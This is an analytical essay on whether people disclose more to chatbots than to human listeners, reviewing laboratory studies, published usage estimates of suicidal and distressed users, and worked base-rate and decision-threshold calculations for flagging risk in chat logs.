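Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, started from the old observation that people confide in strangers on trains, whom they will never see again. They had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two consecutive days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and lost relationships. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing, and to the rest as a friendly companion that would get to know them. The companion version also displayed the first day's conversation above the second.

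When loneliness came up on the first day, people felt more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When the chatbot had begun with hobbies, this difference disappeared, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more and were more eager to continue. One participant said that starting with safe topics such as books had made it easier to open up. Others gave the companion vague answers or left out names.

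The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they had been or in how much they wrote. The honesty ratings averaged about 6.5 out of 7, which left almost no room for improvement. The stranger was also not quite as presented, because the researchers logged everything participants typed to it for debugging and word counts, although they did not read it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study by a team at Google DeepMind, gives a slightly better picture of how disclosure develops. In it, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the model kept a summary of earlier conversations, a second used a profile from a questionnaire completed beforehand, and a third had no information about the participants. People's sense of closeness to the model depended more on how often they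 had talked to it than on whether it had any information about them. Personalisation did change how people shared information and how they felt about sharing it, but the two kinds had different effects, so the study doesn't support a simple rule that people disclose more to a personalised chatbot.

The team also turned away 82 applicants whose answers to the first questionnaire were too sparse or too uniform to build a profile from. This made sense for testing personalisation, but it may have excluded some of the people most reluctant to disclose anything.

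### Willingness, amount, intimacy and truth

The results of these experiments differ partly because they measure different aspects of disclosure. Willingness is what people say they would tell, and it is all that Alsaad and colleagues measured. Amount is how much people tell, usually counted in words or symptoms. Intimacy is how personal the information is. Truth is whether the information is accurate, which matters most for triage.

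These measures can give conflicting results within a single study. Warren-Smith and colleagues' participants wrote more to Sam but more emotionally to Chatbot D12, so which was the better listener depends on whether one measures length or emotional content. A safety team would find more of interest in five words about wanting to disappear than in a long answer about a gym routine.

How much people disclose and how intimate it is also depend on things other than the listener. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, a perspective-taking exercise increased the quantity and depth of what people told a chatbot. If a short exercise can do that, differences in how two studies word their instructions could easily hide or mimic an effect of talking to a machine.

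None of the experiments checked participants' statements against records, as survey researchers have done with university grades and infections. The closest evidence comes from one student who told Yokotani and colleagues' virtual character about binge eating more than twice a week, but told the psychologist it happened once in six months. At least one of those answers was wrong. The more shameful one is probably true, since few people would invent an eating disorder when talking to a virtual character.

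The alcohol results in the same study show another way that an honest answer can mislead. The character's interview missed three students whose blackouts were enough to qualify as alcohol abuse. It counted another five as cases, although the psychologist's fuller questioning put them below the threshold for the past year. Yokotani and colleagues think that the character let people decide for themselves what counted as a problem. If so, the students may have answered candidly and still been misclassified.

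### Why people might open up

The usual explanation for why people disclose more to machines is that they fear judgement less. Participants in both the Ellie experiment and *Digital Confessions* were less afraid of what a machine would think of them, but in *Digital Confessions* they disclosed nothing more intimate. Other obstacles seem to remain, and lack of trust is the obvious candidate, since the same participants trusted the human more. Somebody may be quite sure that a chatbot won't judge them and still wonder whether it understands them or where the text will end up.

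Felt anonymity has somewhat better support. In *Digital Confessions* it was the only factor that directly affected intimacy. However, the study assigned people to a human or a chatbot and only measured how anonymous they felt, so people who were already inclined to share may have felt more anonymous. The stranger chatbot's advantage on the first day also suggests that anonymity matters. The military results are harder to explain. Lucas and colleagues cite a larger study by Warner and colleagues in which soldiers reported two to four times as many symptoms on anonymous forms as on official ones, but the National Guard members in their own study reported hardly more. Only volunteers filled in Warner's anonymous forms, and Lucas and colleagues had only 24 people, so neither result settles whether anonymity makes soldiers report more symptoms.

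Rapport is the sense that a conversation is flowing and the other party is attentive. Lucas and colleagues argue that it explains why people told the character more than the anonymous form, since both were equally private. But they did not vary rapport, and people might also remember more when they talk freely, to anyone, than when they tick boxes. Yokotani and colleagues measured rapport and found that students felt far more of it with the psychologist. The students also told him more about mood and anxiety, as the theory would predict, but rapport can't explain why four of them told only the character about the worst of their eating problems. Rapport may help people disclose problems that are painful to describe but do little to help them disclose embarrassing ones.

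Giving a machine a face mostly doesn't make people more candid, which suggests that rapport isn't the main reason they disclose to it. Kang and Morie (2013) asked 294 people online about lying and other misbehaviour, using either an on-screen character or plain text, and found no overall difference in how much people tried to look good. Their character had no facial expressions, so it was a poor test of warmth. But they also cite an experiment in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a character than to text or a voice. A study summarised in *From robots to chatbots* found that users disclosed less when a chatbot's interface had a visual cue. Gratch and colleagues mention another study in which patients' answers became more socially desirable over time with a virtual character and less so with a text-based system. Most people type to chatbots and see only text, so the results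 from systems without a face are probably more relevant.

Reciprocity means that people disclose in return for disclosure. In the experiment described in PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, people seemed to disclose more to an AI partner that talked about its own supposed feelings, but this came from analysing the language of the chats, and the influence could have run both ways. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews experiments that deliberately varied the machine's disclosures and reports mixed results. In one, a self-disclosing chatbot encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and in another, deep disclosures by the chatbot failed to create intimacy. *You Go First* tested with 86 people whether a supposed chatbot helped a friendship to form by disclosing things about itself, and its preliminary findings showed no significant difference from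 a chatbot that didn't. Kang and Morie also found no overall difference in people's answers when their character admitted to telling lies. Self-conscious people did give more honest-looking answers than other people to the self-disclosing character, but this was one comparison among several in a preliminary analysis.

Constant availability may matter more than any of these in daily life, but none of the experiments tests it. They all put someone in front of a human or machine listener at a time the researchers had arranged or approved. A person who can't sleep at three in the morning often has no human to talk to, and so either tells a chatbot or tells nobody. A laboratory comparison of two available listeners can't show how many people are in that position.

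### Who tells machines more, and about what

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Sample analysed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Ellie framed as software or as run by a person | Fear of judgement; impression management | Up to 145 adults | Less guarded with supposed software |
| Lucas and colleagues, first study | Character, official form and anonymous form | Stress symptoms reported | 24 National Guard members | More to the character |
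| Lucas and colleagues, second study | Character and anonymous form | Stress symptoms reported | 126 service members and veterans | Slightly more to the character (p = 0.08) |
| Yokotani and colleagues | Character and psychologist | Symptoms disclosed | 55 students | Mood and anxiety to the psychologist; eating problems to the character |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner, in Public Health Post | Human partner labelled human or chatbot | Amount disclosed | 98 people | No difference |
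| *Digital Confessions* | Human and chatbot | Self-rated intimacy | 286 people | No difference |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Chatbot labelled human or chatbot | Words; emotion expressed | 22 adults | More words to the "human"; more emotion to the "chatbot" |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined doctor in person, doctor by chat, and chatbot | Willingness | 373 adults | More in person than to the chatbot |
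| Kang and Morie | On-screen character and text | Socially desirable answers | 294 adults | No overall difference |
| Cox and colleagues | Chatbot as stranger or companion | Comfort; self-rated honesty; length | 127 adults | More comfort with the stranger if emotional topics came first; otherwise no clear difference in disclosure |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalised and ordinary language models | Attitudes to sharing; information shared | 992 adults | Depended on the kind of personalisation |

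Machines have the greatest advantage over human listeners when the topic is shameful and the human is unappealing to talk to. Soldiers with careers to protect, students embarrassed about their eating and people who would otherwise think a stranger was watching through a screen all seem to hold back less with a virtual character. The advantage disappears when people discuss everyday worries with a friendly partner, and it can reverse when the human is a skilled clinician or the subject is trivial. This pattern is an interpretation of studies that differ in almost every other way, and the study of an imagined consultation about hallucinations doesn't fit it.

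The later studies may also look less favourable because people have learned that telling a computer something carries risks, an explanation Weisband and Kiesler suggested for the earlier decline. Someone told today that a listener is automated may have read about companies reviewing chats, and might feel watched by the machine too. But the later studies also used different topics and people.

The biggest gap in this research is that no experiment set out to compare what people in a crisis tell a machine about suicide or violence with what they tell a person. The experiments recruited students, veterans and paid volunteers, mostly for conversations lasting minutes. A man who is planning to hurt someone has a stronger reason than embarrassment to hide it from a psychologist, and he may have the same reason to hide it from a chatbot if he suspects that somebody might read what he types.

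## What usage data and chat logs show

Unlike the laboratory experiments, chatbot companies' logs contain messages that people in real distress wrote at a time of their own choosing. The logs show how often a platform receives a certain kind of disclosure, but they provide no comparison with disclosure to a human listener.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published the most widely quoted figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One user can fall into several of these categories, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

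Estimates of the number of people affected depend on the user count applied to the percentages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives weekly figures of 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for psychosis or mania, which implies about 800 million users. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an NPR report from August 2026, uses 900 million and arrives at 1.35 million for the suicide category. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which would raise the numbers to 1.8 million and 840,000. That last conversion is shaky because it applies a 2025 rate to a different set of users. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the user base has since become more global and more diverse.

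OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis, said they might change materially as its methods and users changed, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. It also noted that small differences in measurement matter a lot when conversations are this rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would come to 0.05% of users, a third of the whole suicide figure. The announcement doesn't include the classifier's error rate, or how often clinicians agreed that a user's message was an indicator. When clinicians judged the chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

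The message figures are harder to interpret than the user figures. OpenAI put the share of messages with suicidal indicators at 0.05%, a third of the share of users it flagged. If the flagged users were the only people sending those messages, each would be sending about a third as many suicide-related messages as an average user sends messages of any kind. The same calculation gives a seventh for psychosis and mania (0.01% of messages) and a fifth for emotional attachment (0.03%). The suicide ratio may be higher because its message count uses a wider definition and so includes messages from people the user count leaves out, or because the flagged users write a great deal, and the published figures fit either explanation.

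Newer prevalence figures are scarce. NPR was still using the October 2025 percentage ten months later. Anthropic's account of its suicide and self-harm classifier describes what triggers it but not how often this happens. The figures OpenAI published on teenagers in October 2026 cover time spent on ChatGPT, not the content of conversations. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours straight.

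### The parts of an observed rate

A platform's observed rate combines several quantities that researchers would like to know separately:

observed rate = (share of users with the problem × share of those who raise it × share of those who are explicit × share of those whom the classifier detects) + false flags

Greater candour would raise the second quantity and perhaps the third, but the platform has data only on the total. The table uses invented numbers for 100,000 weekly users, chosen so that the total matches OpenAI's 0.15%.

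| | Starting case | Half the distress, twice the candour | Twice the candour, vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have suicidal thoughts this week | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mention them to the chatbot | 200 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Are explicit about planning or intent | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (25%) |
| Detected | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 60 | 60 |
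| Total flagged | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Users are twice as willing to talk in the second and third cases as in the first, but in the third they are less direct. The company would report the same figure in all three cases. To infer candour from the 0.15%, someone would need to know how many users have suicidal thoughts, which requires asking them some other way.

Changes in detection can affect the measured rate of self-harm and distress in chat logs more than anything else. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Users may have been typing the same things then as they did later. If OpenAI also starts counting the indirect cues it has since trained ChatGPT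 to recognise, the rate could rise without any change in what people write.

### A comparison with a national survey

The obvious source for the missing number is a survey. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health finds that about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide in a given year. Compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, that seems to imply that 33 people have such thoughts for every user who reveals them.

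But the 5% figure covers a year and the 0.15% figure covers a week. If each person in the 5% had suicidal thoughts in only one week, and those weeks were spread evenly over the year, about 0.1% of adults would have them in any given week. If all of them had such thoughts every week, the weekly figure would be 5%. So even if ChatGPT's users were exactly like American adults, the number flagged could be anywhere from 3% to about 150% of the number who had suicidal thoughts that week. The low end would mean that nearly everyone with such thoughts didn't mention them to ChatGPT, and the high end that the classifier flagged people who didn't have them.

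OpenAI's weekly figure can't be converted to a yearly one because OpenAI hasn't said how much its flagged users overlap from one week to the next. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were flagged every week, to 7.8%, well above the survey's figure, if different people were flagged each week.

The definitions don't match either. The survey covers serious thoughts of suicide, while OpenAI's user figure covers planning or intent. Making a suicide plan is closer to OpenAI's category, and between 1% and 2% of American adults report having done so in the past year, several times fewer than the 5%. But a plan reported on a questionnaire still differs from a sentence that a classifier labels as intent. The survey figure also depends on candour, because people who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone may not report them in a survey.

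The two groups also differ. ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, while the survey covers adults in one country, many of whom have never used a chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT twice a year counts fully in a survey of users but appears in only two weekly totals. A sound comparison would ask a random sample of users about the past week and, with their permission, check their answers against what they typed.

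### Studies of conversations

The amount of emotional conversation on a platform depends heavily on what the platform is for. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Studies Emotional Effect of AI Usage* (2025) reports that OpenAI, working with the MIT Media Lab, found emotional engagement with ChatGPT to be "rare in real-world usage". On Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, a study of donated chats found emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions. People use the two products for different things, so attributing such a gap to candour would be a mistake.

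*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. For an extra $20, 237 of them also shared their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. A language model sorted the messages by how much they disclosed. A "high" message contained something personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable, a "low" one mentioned the user without anything sensitive, and the rest did not mention the user. The model's labels agreed with those of three human annotators 92% of the time on average. Topic-modelling software then identified what the conversations were about.

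Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Low-disclosure conversations covered topics such as philosophy and the limits of what one can learn. The 18.0% is 120 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 18.0% is a share of conversations that the researchers had already selected for being intimate, on a platform built for intimacy, while OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week, whatever they used it for.

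The donors were also unusual. They chose which conversations to share, so some may have withheld those from their worst nights and others may have chosen the ones that meant most to them. They had to install a browser extension and download files, which would put off people less comfortable with computers. The average donor contributed about 20 sessions, and a few people who often discussed suicide could have raised the percentage considerably. The software examined each session separately, so it could not follow a crisis across several conversations.

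Anthropic studied emotional conversations with Claude using a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025, so it didn't have to rely on volunteers. Its automated tool, Clio, analysed them in a way meant to protect users' privacy. In pilot tests on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the company compared Claude's labels with human ones and accepted its definitions once the two sets agreed more than 80% of the time. This is a loose standard for anything rare. If 5% of an ordinary sample were emotional, a labeller that marked no conversations as emotional would agree with the humans 95% of the time.

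Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as refusing to support self-harm. It also found that users' language typically became more positive as a conversation went on. These findings don't show how candid users were, and someone can end a chat politely without feeling any better. The study also counted conversations rather than users, so it doesn't show how many people had the emotional ones.

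Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated 240 mental health chats, each based on a different profile from an American health survey. Claude played the person in the profile, and one of OpenAI's GPT models played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. A GPT model then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the simulated user, such as age, occupation and level of depression. Its first guesses matched the profiles 76.5% of the time, and one conversation exposed about a third of the profile on that measure.

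Wang and colleagues also compared the simulated chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The amount of disclosure was almost identical, at 9.03 facts per conversation against 9.11, but the content differed. Mental health conditions came up in 97.5% of the simulated chats and 57.5% of the real sessions, and the level of depression in 85.8% and 27.4%. Age and sex, which real patients tend to reveal unintentionally, came up far less often in the simulations. The patients in the simulated chats were software, and the researchers attribute the difference to the prompt, so the higher figures are not evidence that people tell chatbots more than they tell counsellors.

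The study is more useful as a warning about the word "explicit". A user who never mentions a diagnosis may still reveal one through remarks about sleep, work and family. If a company's classifier picks up such hints, its count will combine deliberate disclosures with diagnoses inferred from the remarks of people who did not mean to disclose anything.

### What else can look like candour

There are at least four reasons a chatbot might receive more statements about suicide than a clinic or helpline with a similar number of users, even if nobody is being more open.

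Distressed people may use the chatbot more often than others, which would raise the rate of distress among active users even if nobody became more candid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 account holders are distressed and log in every week, while the other 950 log in every second week. In an average week, the active users are those 50 and about 475 of the others, so 9.5% of active users are distressed, compared with 5% of account holders.

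It isn't clear whether distressed people are heavier users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively generally reported higher well-being. Among the roughly 12% who used it mainly for companionship, that association disappeared, and those who were more willing to disclose reported lower well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were also more willing to disclose to the characters. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether unhappy people seek out companions or companions make people unhappy. Either would concentrate unhappy people among those who disclose most, so the distinction hardly matters for an observed rate.

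One person can also disclose the same thing many times. Somebody who writes 40 messages about suicide in a week adds 40 to the message count and one to the weekly user count. If the same person writes about it every week for ten weeks, the platform records ten weekly users. "More than a million people a week" could therefore be largely the same people each week, rather than a new million. Patients repeat themselves to therapists too, but weekly appointments limit how often they can.

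A line that a user writes in character can look just like a confession. Dark or risky role-play appeared in 30.7% of the sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected, and romantic role-play in 68.0%. Anthropic excluded content creation from its study because such requests made up a large part of its first validation sample. The exclusion removes most novelists, but also anyone who uses a story to describe their own life.

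Questions about other people cause a similar problem. A mother asking how to talk to a suicidal son will use many of the same words he would. A clinic receptionist knows which of them is the patient, but a chatbot has to work it out from the text. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it counted worried relatives or writers, so an unknown share of the 0.15% may be people who were never at risk.

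### Disclosures that reach nobody else

Some disclosures matter regardless of the overall rate because the person makes them only to a chatbot. The best-documented case is Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. According to MPR News, she had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, using a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says that Rottenberg had not told her parents or her best friend how bad things were, and that her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The family learned about the conversations months after her death, when the friend asked to look at her laptop. The log was almost 1,800 pages long, and much of it was about recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy.

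She had people to talk to. She was living with her parents and seeing a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Reiley now thinks shame kept her daughter silent, because she had always been successful and saw falling apart as a failure. This agrees with the Reddit and survey evidence that people turn to AI because they fear being a burden or being judged. ChatGPT recommended a therapist and gave her the number of a crisis line. That advice was of limited use because she already had a therapist and wasn't telling them the truth. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot should have explored why she didn't want to tell anyone else.

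The log is strong evidence that a person can tell a machine something grave and tell nobody else, but it can't show what would have happened without the machine. Reiley believes that her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and that her daughter might still be alive. If so, the chatbot displaced a disclosure that a person would otherwise have heard. Her daughter might instead have said nothing to anyone, in which case the disclosure exists only because of the chatbot. The chat log would look the same either way, but in the first case the chatbot makes people in danger harder for others to notice, and in the second it creates the only chance to notice them.

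Surveys suggest that Rottenberg's secrecy was not unusual, though they measure something milder. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that more than half were already using chatbots, and that two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Prinstein said that the children used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". Such reasons need not involve danger (a child may be cheating on homework, for example), and the child may have shared them with a friend.

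More people are now able to confide in this way. MPR News cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools for their mental health, a category that includes chatbots, and a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that put the figure for teenagers and young adults at up to one in five. Neither figure shows how many of these people also talk to a therapist or a friend. To count disclosures made only to a chatbot, researchers would have to ask people what they told it and who else knows, and they would still miss anyone who, like Rottenberg, died before being surveyed.

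### How serious the disclosures are

Very little is known about how these disclosures vary in severity. OpenAI's user figure covers potential suicidal planning or intent and excludes passing thoughts, so it should reflect the more serious disclosures. But "potential" intent could range from a bleak remark about not seeing the point of next year to a plan for the same evening, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown. Its message figure includes milder signs, but subtracting a share of users from a share of messages would not show how many people had only passing thoughts.

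The 18.0% figure for Character.AI has the same weakness. It includes conversations that involved suicidal thoughts, whether the user was recalling adolescence or was in an emergency. Anthropic does sort messages about suicide into clearly concerning, ambiguous and benign ones, but it does so to test its models, using examples it wrote. The proportions reflect what the testers wanted to examine, so they don't measure how often real users send each kind of message.

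Software might be able to grade severity across millions of real chats, although results from simulated ones give some reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues split their simulated patient profiles evenly among low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Where the model inferred the level from the conversation, its first guess was right 64.8% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing, so the text clearly carries some information. But the model was still wrong about a third of the time, even though the simulated patients talked about their symptoms far more than real ones do. General distress also differs from danger and may be easier to detect.

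Human reviewers can probably judge severity best, at least in the cases that reach them. Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme, a reviewer alerts the contact only after finding a serious safety concern. The company told NPR that the feature had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If it published how many conversations its reviewers read and how many led to an alert, outsiders could estimate for the first time what share of those cases a trained person considered serious. The estimate would cover only people who had chosen a contact, and users who have confided in nobody may be especially unlikely to name one.

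## How greater disclosure changes the meaning of a warning sign

Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how serious users' disclosures are. The calculations below show how much depends on their seriousness. The numbers are invented, except for OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent and the results of named studies.

### Finding the words

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in one week and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, write a message containing a warning sign. A hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of those 1,500 people, but it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 11.9% of the 11,335 people flagged would have written a message containing a warning sign.

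This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of users with true flags, and the denominator is that share plus the share with false flags. The table shows the fraction under different invented assumptions.

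| Base rate of the indicator | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57.5% |
| 0.30% | 99% | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21.3% |

Specificity matters so much because almost everybody is a non-case. Raising it by less than one percentage point removes nine false flags in ten. Doubling the base rate also helps, but less. If people wrote indicators twice as often because they were more candid with machines, each flag would be better evidence that the user had written an indicator.

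The rare-disease comparison in OpenAI's note on precision and recall, if anything, understates the problem of false alarms. In a population of one million, a test with the hypothetical accuracy above for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would find 90 sick people and wrongly flag 9,999 healthy ones.

The same arithmetic limits how OpenAI could have reached its 0.15% estimate. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1% of users, nearly seven times that estimate. If the 0.15% is a raw count of flagged users, specificity must have been at least 99.85%. Otherwise, the company must have corrected the count.

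Odds make these calculations quicker. Before any flag, the odds that a user wrote an indicator are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). This ratio is how many times more common flags are among true cases than among non-cases. Here it is 90, so the odds become 90 to 666, a probability of 11.9%, as before.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a probability from 1% to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25% and 99 to raise it to 50%. They doubt that any tool for predicting suicide can achieve such ratios. A classifier that detects a certain kind of sentence might achieve them, because the sentence is in the text. Models that predict what someone will do next have to infer it, and they are much less accurate.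 In the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled sensitivities were generally below 50%.

### From the words to the danger

Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 people are in immediate danger, and compare what they would tell a person with what they would tell a machine. To isolate the effect of candour, assume for now that the listener understands every disclosure correctly. All the numbers in the table are invented.

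| | To a person | To a machine | To a machine, if fewer others disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger and disclose | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Not in danger and disclose | 300 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Share of disclosers in danger | 9.1% | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| In danger and silent | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a silent person is in danger | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Fifty more people in danger disclose to the machine than to a person, which is the main benefit of candour. But each disclosure to the machine is weaker evidence of danger, because ten times as many people who are not in danger disclose to it. Silence is more reassuring, although a silent person was already very unlikely to be in danger.

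In the last column, the same 80 people in danger disclose, but only 600 others do, so a disclosure to the machine is stronger evidence of danger than one to a person.

Predictive value rises only if disclosure grows by a larger factor among people in danger than among everyone else. Among people in danger, it grows from 30 to 80, a factor of about 2.7. If disclosure among the others grew by the same factor, from 300 to 800, the share of disclosers in danger would stay at 9.1%. That share falls if more than 800 of the others disclose and rises if fewer do. The rule holds for any number of people in danger, as long as that number is the same in both settings.

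Disclosure has less room to grow among people in danger than among the others. If 30 of the 100 people in danger would tell a person, disclosure in that group can grow at most 3.3-fold, whereas disclosure by the others could grow more than three thousandfold. If 60 of the 100 would already tell a person, the limit is 1.7-fold. Predictive value therefore seems more likely to fall where clinicians already hear from most people in danger, and a rise is more plausible where those people hide the danger.

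The evidence doesn't settle whether greater disclosure more often makes a warning sign a stronger or a weaker indicator of risk. In Lucas and colleagues' second military study, the extra symptoms came from people who had looked less ill on a checklist, which suggests a weaker indicator, unless those people had hidden symptoms on the checklist too. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she kept from her therapist, and disclosure of that kind would make the indicator stronger. No study has measured how much disclosure increases both among people at risk and among people who aren't.

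Classifier errors complicate this. Suppose the chatbot's classifier again has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for indicators, and that every disclosure counts as an indicator. If users were only as candid with the chatbot as with a person, it would flag about 10,300 people, of whom 28 (0.27%) would be in danger. With the 3,080 disclosures users make to the chatbot, it would flag about 12,700, of whom 72 (0.57%) would be in danger. Greater candour therefore doubles the predictive value of a flag, even though it cuts the predictive value of a real disclosure by more than two thirds.

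This happens because about 10,000 false flags outnumber the real disclosures in both cases. Once human reviewers discard the false flags, the share in danger is 2.6%, not 9.1%. A company that tracked only how often its flags led to real emergencies could conclude that disclosures were becoming more dangerous when they were becoming less so.

### What a mistake costs

Whether 2.6% is enough to act on depends on what the action is. Let p be the probability that a user is in danger. A company that acts risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. A company that does nothing risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when p is above

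threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a needless helpline message does 1 and a needless police visit does 50. These figures are also invented. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or 0.1%, for the message and 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%, for the visit.

In the example, someone who tells a person "I'm going to kill myself tonight" has a 9.1% chance of being in danger, which is enough to justify a visit. Someone who types the same words to the machine has a 2.6% chance, which justifies only the message. Visiting all 330 people who disclosed to a person would prevent 30,000 units of harm from missed cases and cause 15,000 units of needless harm. Visiting all 3,080 who disclosed to the machine would prevent 80,000 units and cause 150,000 units.

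The formula overstates the benefit of responding, because it assumes that acting removes all the harm of a miss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) counts only the harm that acting prevents. In its ovarian cancer example, a missed tumour has a harm of 95 and needless surgery a harm of 5. A woman whose doctors find and treat the tumour still faces a harm of 15, so the benefit of finding it is 80, and the threshold for surgery is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

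Applying this to the invented costs raises both thresholds. If a police visit prevents 80% of the harm, its threshold becomes 50 ÷ 850, or 5.9%. If a helpline message prevents only 5%, its threshold rises from 0.1% to 2.0%, just under the 2.6% of the people who disclosed to the machine. The message is worth sending to all of them only if it prevents at least 3.75% of the harm.

### Matching the response to the risk

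Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a model can be worth using for one suicide intervention but not another, and that a low predictive value may not matter if the response is harmless and has other benefits. They also want models to give probabilities instead of sorting people into "high" and "low" risk, since those labels can separate patients whose risks are almost identical.

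The threshold can also depend on a person's circumstances. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might set a higher threshold for admitting a patient with strong social support. A chatbot company often doesn't know whether a user lives alone or with a supportive family.

Companies can also gather more information before they decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for doctors who can order a test. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For a chatbot, the test could be asking a follow-up question or having a reviewer read the whole conversation.

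Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot asks all 3,080 disclosers a follow-up question, and that 70 of the 80 people in danger and 300 of the 3,000 others give a worrying answer. Of those 370 people, 18.9% are in danger, well above either version of the threshold for a visit. Among the remaining 2,710, the share is 0.4%, which is enough to justify a message if it prevents all of the harm, but not if it prevents only 5%.

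Visiting the 370 would reach 70 people in danger and involve 300 needless visits, whereas in the human setting the same number of needless visits reached only 30. Greater candour can therefore make triage much better, even though it makes each disclosure weaker evidence of danger, if the follow-up question works. It may not work if people stop being candid once they sense that the chatbot is assessing them. False alarms also affect the reviewers. Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn of "alarm fatigue", which sets in when staff see so many false alarms that they stop taking them seriously.

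### When a miss seems too grave to price

Many people will object to putting a rare catastrophe on the same scale as a common nuisance. If a missed emergency counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless visit as 50, then 20 needless visits are as bad as one missed emergency, which may end in a death. They will say that a thousand people irritated by a banner are surely not as bad as that, so the company should do whatever it takes to avoid the catastrophe.

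Real decisions often fit this view better than they fit the formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that people often violate expected utility theory, from which the threshold is derived, and that researchers have built alternative models in which people try to avoid regret. A reviewer who dismissed a message from someone who then died would probably regret it far more than arranging 20 needless visits.

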